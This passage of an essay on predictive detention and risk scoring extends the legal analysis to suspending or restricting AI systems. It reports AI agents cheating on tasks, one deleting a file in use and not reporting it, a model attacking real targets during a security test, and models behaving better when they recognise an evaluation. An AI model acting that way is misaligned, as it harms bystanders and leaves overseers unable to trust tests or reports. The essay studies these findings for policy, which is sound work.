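Profiling can also appear to confirm itself. Suppose police search 600 people from one group and 400 from another, and find drugs on 10% of each. They make 60 arrests in the first group and 40 in the second. Anyone who looks only at arrests will think the first group needs more policing, although both groups behaved the same way. A scoring tool that counts those arrests will then rate members of the first group as riskier. Harcourt also argues that relying on prediction gradually changes people's idea of just punishment, so that they come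 to think a sentence should be based on risk.

Defenders of scoring tools reply that judges have biases too. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that in Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia study, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those given to white defendants with the same risk score. Researchers can run a tool on thousands of old cases and measure its errors, which they can't do with a judge's intuition. Imrey and Dawid, discussing unreliable scoring, also see it as a strength of these tools that anyone can analyse their mistakes.

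This reply answers critics who would return to unaided judgement. But the Virginia judges saw the scores, so a tool that only advises judges does not remove their bias. The reply also doesn't answer Starr, since a judge who openly added a year because the defendant was a man would be acting wrongly too. Courts can meet part of her objection by using scores only to shorten or soften sentences, as Virginia does for drug and property offenders, though people who get worse scores for being young or male would still miss out on the leniency.

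### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans the sale and use of AI systems that rely only on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble gives examples of characteristics that are not enough, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car. It also cites the presumption of innocence and the principle that people should be judged on what they have actually done.

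The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police can therefore use AI to help analyse evidence against a suspect. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

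The ban would cover an AI version of Mayson's check at the licence office if the system relied only on visitors' ages, addresses and similar details. It probably does not cover a tool that predicts reoffending largely from past convictions, because those record what the person did. The Act instead treats such tools as high-risk and sets requirements for them, including on data quality and human oversight.

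Because the ban uses the word "solely", a developer might try to escape it by adding one old conviction to a profile that otherwise consists of debts and addresses. Regulators could prevent this by checking whether the conviction makes any real difference to the predictions.

The ban also applies only to AI systems, so a police officer who makes the same prediction from the same traits does not break it. On Schauer's argument, though, the officer is generalising just as much.

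## What the legal record supports for restricting AI systems

The European ban concerns AI systems that predict what people will do. The state may also want to restrict an AI system because of what the system itself might do. Several lawyers and philosophers have begun to discuss such restrictions using the law of detention, commitment and quarantine. Whether they need that law depends on whether an AI system can have rights or interests.

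### Suspending an AI system that has rights

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari oppose rights for AI because they fear this would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law could let the state shut down such a system even if it were legally a person. They don't think any current system qualifies as a person, and they take no position on whether anyone should build one that would.

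Alexander and Simon start with the kind of legal person an AI system would be. Companies are legal persons, but the state creates them and can dissolve them, so a company run by an AI system raises no new problem. The hard case is an AI system that counts as a natural person, the category humans belong to, because the state can't cancel a natural person's basic rights at will. They suggest that such a system would have a right to continued existence, much like a human's right to life.

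Deleting the system would violate that right, but suspending it would not. Suspension stops the system but saves its current state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that someone can restart it where it left off. On this account, suspension takes away only liberty, which the law already restricts through quarantine and pretrial detention. Unlike a prisoner, who experiences his detention and ages during it, a suspended system would experience nothing.

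Courts that balance rights also look for the least restrictive measure that will work. If suspending an AI system would prevent the harm, a court could hardly approve deleting it on a prediction alone. Alexander and Simon would consider deletion only after a trial for a grave crime, under the standards that apply to the death penalty.

A system would be suspended before its hearing, because a dangerous system might act fast. A separate monitoring system, which would not be a person, would suspend any system that showed certain signs of risk. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it. The suspended system could not speak for itself, so an agent it had chosen in advance would argue its case. The board's decision could be appealed and would be reviewed periodically, and the government might have to justify each extension of the suspension by showing that no new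 method would make the system safe. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

### How well the precedents fit

Alexander and Simon admit that acting on predictions may be the most controversial part of their proposal. They answer that American law already has precedents for doing so, including COMPAS scores, sexually violent predator laws and no-fly lists.

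Risk-based sentencing and civil commitment support restricting AI systems less than they seem to, because courts have limited how far each can rely on predicted dangerousness. Wisconsin's judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison. Kansas could commit Leroy Hendricks only because he also had difficulty controlling himself, and *Foucha* stopped Louisiana from holding a man who was dangerous but no longer mentally ill.

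An AI that counted as a person would probably be more like Foucha than Hendricks. Alexander and Simon's suggested criteria for personhood include reasoning, acting on moral principles and keeping promises. A system that met them would be responsible for what it did, and American law rarely lets the state confine responsible people just because they are dangerous, unless they have been charged with or convicted of a crime. Commitment would be a good precedent only for a system that had lost control of its behaviour, perhaps because a malfunction had changed its goals. Quarantine is a better precedent because it requires neither fault nor disorder.

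The criteria create a second difficulty. Alexander and Simon say that a system nobody could align with moral principles probably would not count as a person, so the state could switch it off without any of these procedures. Evidence of danger could then deprive a system of the hearing at which its agent would dispute that evidence. Kansas had a similar problem when it used a man's past crimes to prove both his abnormality and his dangerousness. A fair law would have to settle a system's status before anyone accused it of being dangerous.

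Periodic review has a poor record with people. Minnesota fully discharged nobody from its programme for about twenty years, and the Parole Board in England could release IPP prisoners only if it was satisfied that they were safe. Putting the burden of proof on the government would avoid the English mistake. But a prisoner can take a course or grow older, while a suspended system stays as it was. Its suspension would end only if somebody did research on it, and officials would have little reason to pay for that. Alexander and Simon mention that the law might require the government to fund such research every year, and their scheme probably can't work without that requirement.

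They also understate the harm suspension could do. When a system restarts after ten years, its projects might be finished and the people it worked with gone. That is still much less harm than ten years in prison, so the break-even risk is lower. In the earlier example, it was 10% for a crime 20 times as bad as jail. If suspension did a hundredth as much harm as jail and removed all the risk, it would be 0.05%. A state could then suspend almost any powerful system, unless it also counted the harm to the people who depended on it.

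### Whether confinement wrongs an innocent AI

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. By the time the company releases her, she is conscious, according to the best science at the time, and at least as capable as an ordinary adult. To make sure she is safe, the company keeps her in a secure facility and in simulated worlds, and blocks her attempts to leave. Bradley and Saad think this wrongs her, as imprisoning an innocent human would, and that giving her more freedom inside the facility would not fix it.

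The company could say that it is protecting the public. Bradley and Saad consider this reply when they discuss destroying copies of Emma, which they compare to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could cause a catastrophe. Emma poses no immediate threat. If she is more dangerous than a human scientist, the company made her so, and Bradley and Saad don't think it can plead self-defence against a danger it knowingly created.

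They are also sceptical of the argument that mistreating Emma is the lesser evil, because people have often excused atrocities against outsiders that way. They don't claim that nothing could justify it, but they conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until someone resolves these problems.

The comparison with prison leaves out quarantine, which also confines innocent people, and few object to it if the danger is real and the confinement short. The point about who created the danger is stronger, and it has no parallel in ordinary quarantine, where the state did not infect the carrier. It is a reason for a company that builds a system like Emma to at least pay for her review and treatment, and for finding a way to release her.

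Other writers see the same conflict. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims concluded in a 2025 paper that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension. The research review *AI Welfare* calls identifying this tension the sharpest conceptual contribution of recent work in the field. Moret's *AI Welfare Risks* (2025) argues that restricting the behaviour of near-future systems could harm them, if they have welfare, and describes the conflict with safety as partial.

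### AI systems as products

If an AI system has no moral status, switching it off does not wrong the system, and the closer precedents are licensing and safety testing. An aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft without proving that any particular plane will crash, and a manufacturer has to show that a design is safe before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas in *Addington* the state had to make its case against the patient.

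A regulator that wrongly withdraws a useful AI system harms its users and its developer, who can fairly ask for reasons and an appeal. But von Hirsch's comparison with convicting the innocent doesn't apply, because nobody is confined for years over a crime they would never have committed.

This is the more convincing view of current systems. Alexander and Simon could largely accept it, since they think no current system meets the criteria for natural personhood. Their argument and Bradley and Saad's are about systems that might exist later.

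The hard cases will be systems whose status is uncertain. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would require the company to justify its treatment of her. A regulator unsure of a system's status could prefer measures that would be defensible whether or not it has such interests, such as suspending the system and saving its weights. Alexander and Simon note that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has already promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists.

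### Testing a system thousands of times

R.F. could object that his 36% came from other men. An AI developer can run the same system, or identical copies of it, thousands of times and count how often it misbehaves. The developer can also put a copy in a simulated office or bank and let it misbehave there, which no court could do with a defendant. These tests largely avoid the problem of judging an individual by group statistics. They also partly avoid the problem that courts never learn what detained people would have done if released.

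The security company Gray Swan publishes results of this kind. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

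Copying also multiplies mistakes. When a regulator wrongly approves a model, every copy has the same fault, whereas a court that wrongly releases a dangerous man frees only him.

The tests would also harm a system like Emma. Her developers learn what she would do outside by deceiving her into thinking she has escaped, then erasing her memory and trying again. Bradley and Saad count the deception as a separate wrong. Being able to test a system freely is therefore an advantage only if the tests would not damage any interests the system has.

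A more immediate problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model can suspect this and still behave normally, so the figure doesn't show how many of the results were misleading.

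Telling a model that it is being tested may change how it behaves. In a small experiment reported in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the previous model's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 treats a situation as a test but saying little about how this changes its behaviour.

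People behave well under observation too. Abdul Ballout's conduct reassured both the court and the police before his attack. But a court can usually consider years of a defendant's life when nobody was assessing him, and a new model has no such history.

Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, after it tried to plant malicious code during a security test, targeting real people unconnected with the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real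 people.

### How often serious misconduct happens

Nobody knows the base rate of serious misconduct by AI systems. Measured rates vary enormously, partly because studies measure different things.

| What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated (Gray Swan) | 0.8% |
| Runs in which Gemini 4 Neon cheated (Gray Swan) | 8.0% |
| Runs in which Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated (Gray Swan) | 18.6% |
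| Runs in which Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated (Gray Swan, reported by Faisal) | 62.8% |
| Security test runs in which Mythos 5's unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations (AISI) | 9 of 43 |
| Serious break-ins found in Anthropic's own records | 4 in about 481 million |

The first three figures, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, show large differences between models, but cheating on a task is usually far less serious than attacking someone. Estimates of cheating also depend on how hard researchers look. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that an earlier audit by an American government agency found cheating in 0.3% of its records of one set of security tasks. His own study of 22 models found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. AISI calls its counts of cheating lower bounds because its detector may miss some cases.

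The last two rows differ mainly in what the models had a chance to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The 481 million records described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) include all kinds of training and testing. Fewer than 2% showed enough sign of internet access to warrant closer review, so most of them probably gave the model no opportunity to harm an outsider. In all four break-ins, a testing partner had connected the model to the internet by mistake.

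A regulator would need to know the share of systems that would do serious harm in actual use within some period, which is different from any of these figures. Suppose it audits 10,000 systems with a test that flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The test's likelihood ratio is 18, three times the best in Pollanen's range for tools that assess people.

| | 1% are dangerous | 20% are dangerous |
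|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems flagged | 90 of 100 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Harmless systems flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 400 of 8,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 82% |
| Share of unflagged systems that are dangerous | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The same audit could justify a long suspension in the second case and perhaps only a short one in the first, where it flags more than five harmless systems for each dangerous one. The regulator can't tell which case it is in without knowing the base rate.

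Test awareness makes this worse. If half the dangerous systems the audit would have caught recognised the audit and behaved well, its sensitivity would fall to 45%. At a 20% base rate, about 13% of the systems that passed would then be dangerous, instead of 2.6%.

A second audit could help a great deal. At a 1% base rate, two flags in a row would be right about 77% of the time if the audits erred independently. But the same test would tend to make the same mistake on the same model, so the second audit would have to work differently. This is a good reason for Alexander and Simon's sequence, in which a first alarm leads to a brief suspension and then a closer examination.

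### Acting on a forecast or waiting for proof

Rules for AI developers already differ on whether a prediction is enough to trigger them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for the automation of AI research in the company's own safety policy. In an amended securities filing that November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The forecast was about how fast AI would improve, not whether a model would misbehave.

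A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would require much more of the government. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

Part of this difference is reasonable. A company that restrains itself because of a forecast bears much of the loss if the forecast is wrong, while a government that blocks a model imposes the loss on someone else. India's detention laws show how officials can misuse such a power.

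But an imminence requirement, like the test that freed Charles Rizzo, could make the government wait until the danger was very close, and a model can act much faster than people can. Slobogin's rule for people, that longer or harsher confinement requires a greater risk, would be more sensible here. A government could order a short pause based on a forecast, but would have to prove more to a court to extend it.
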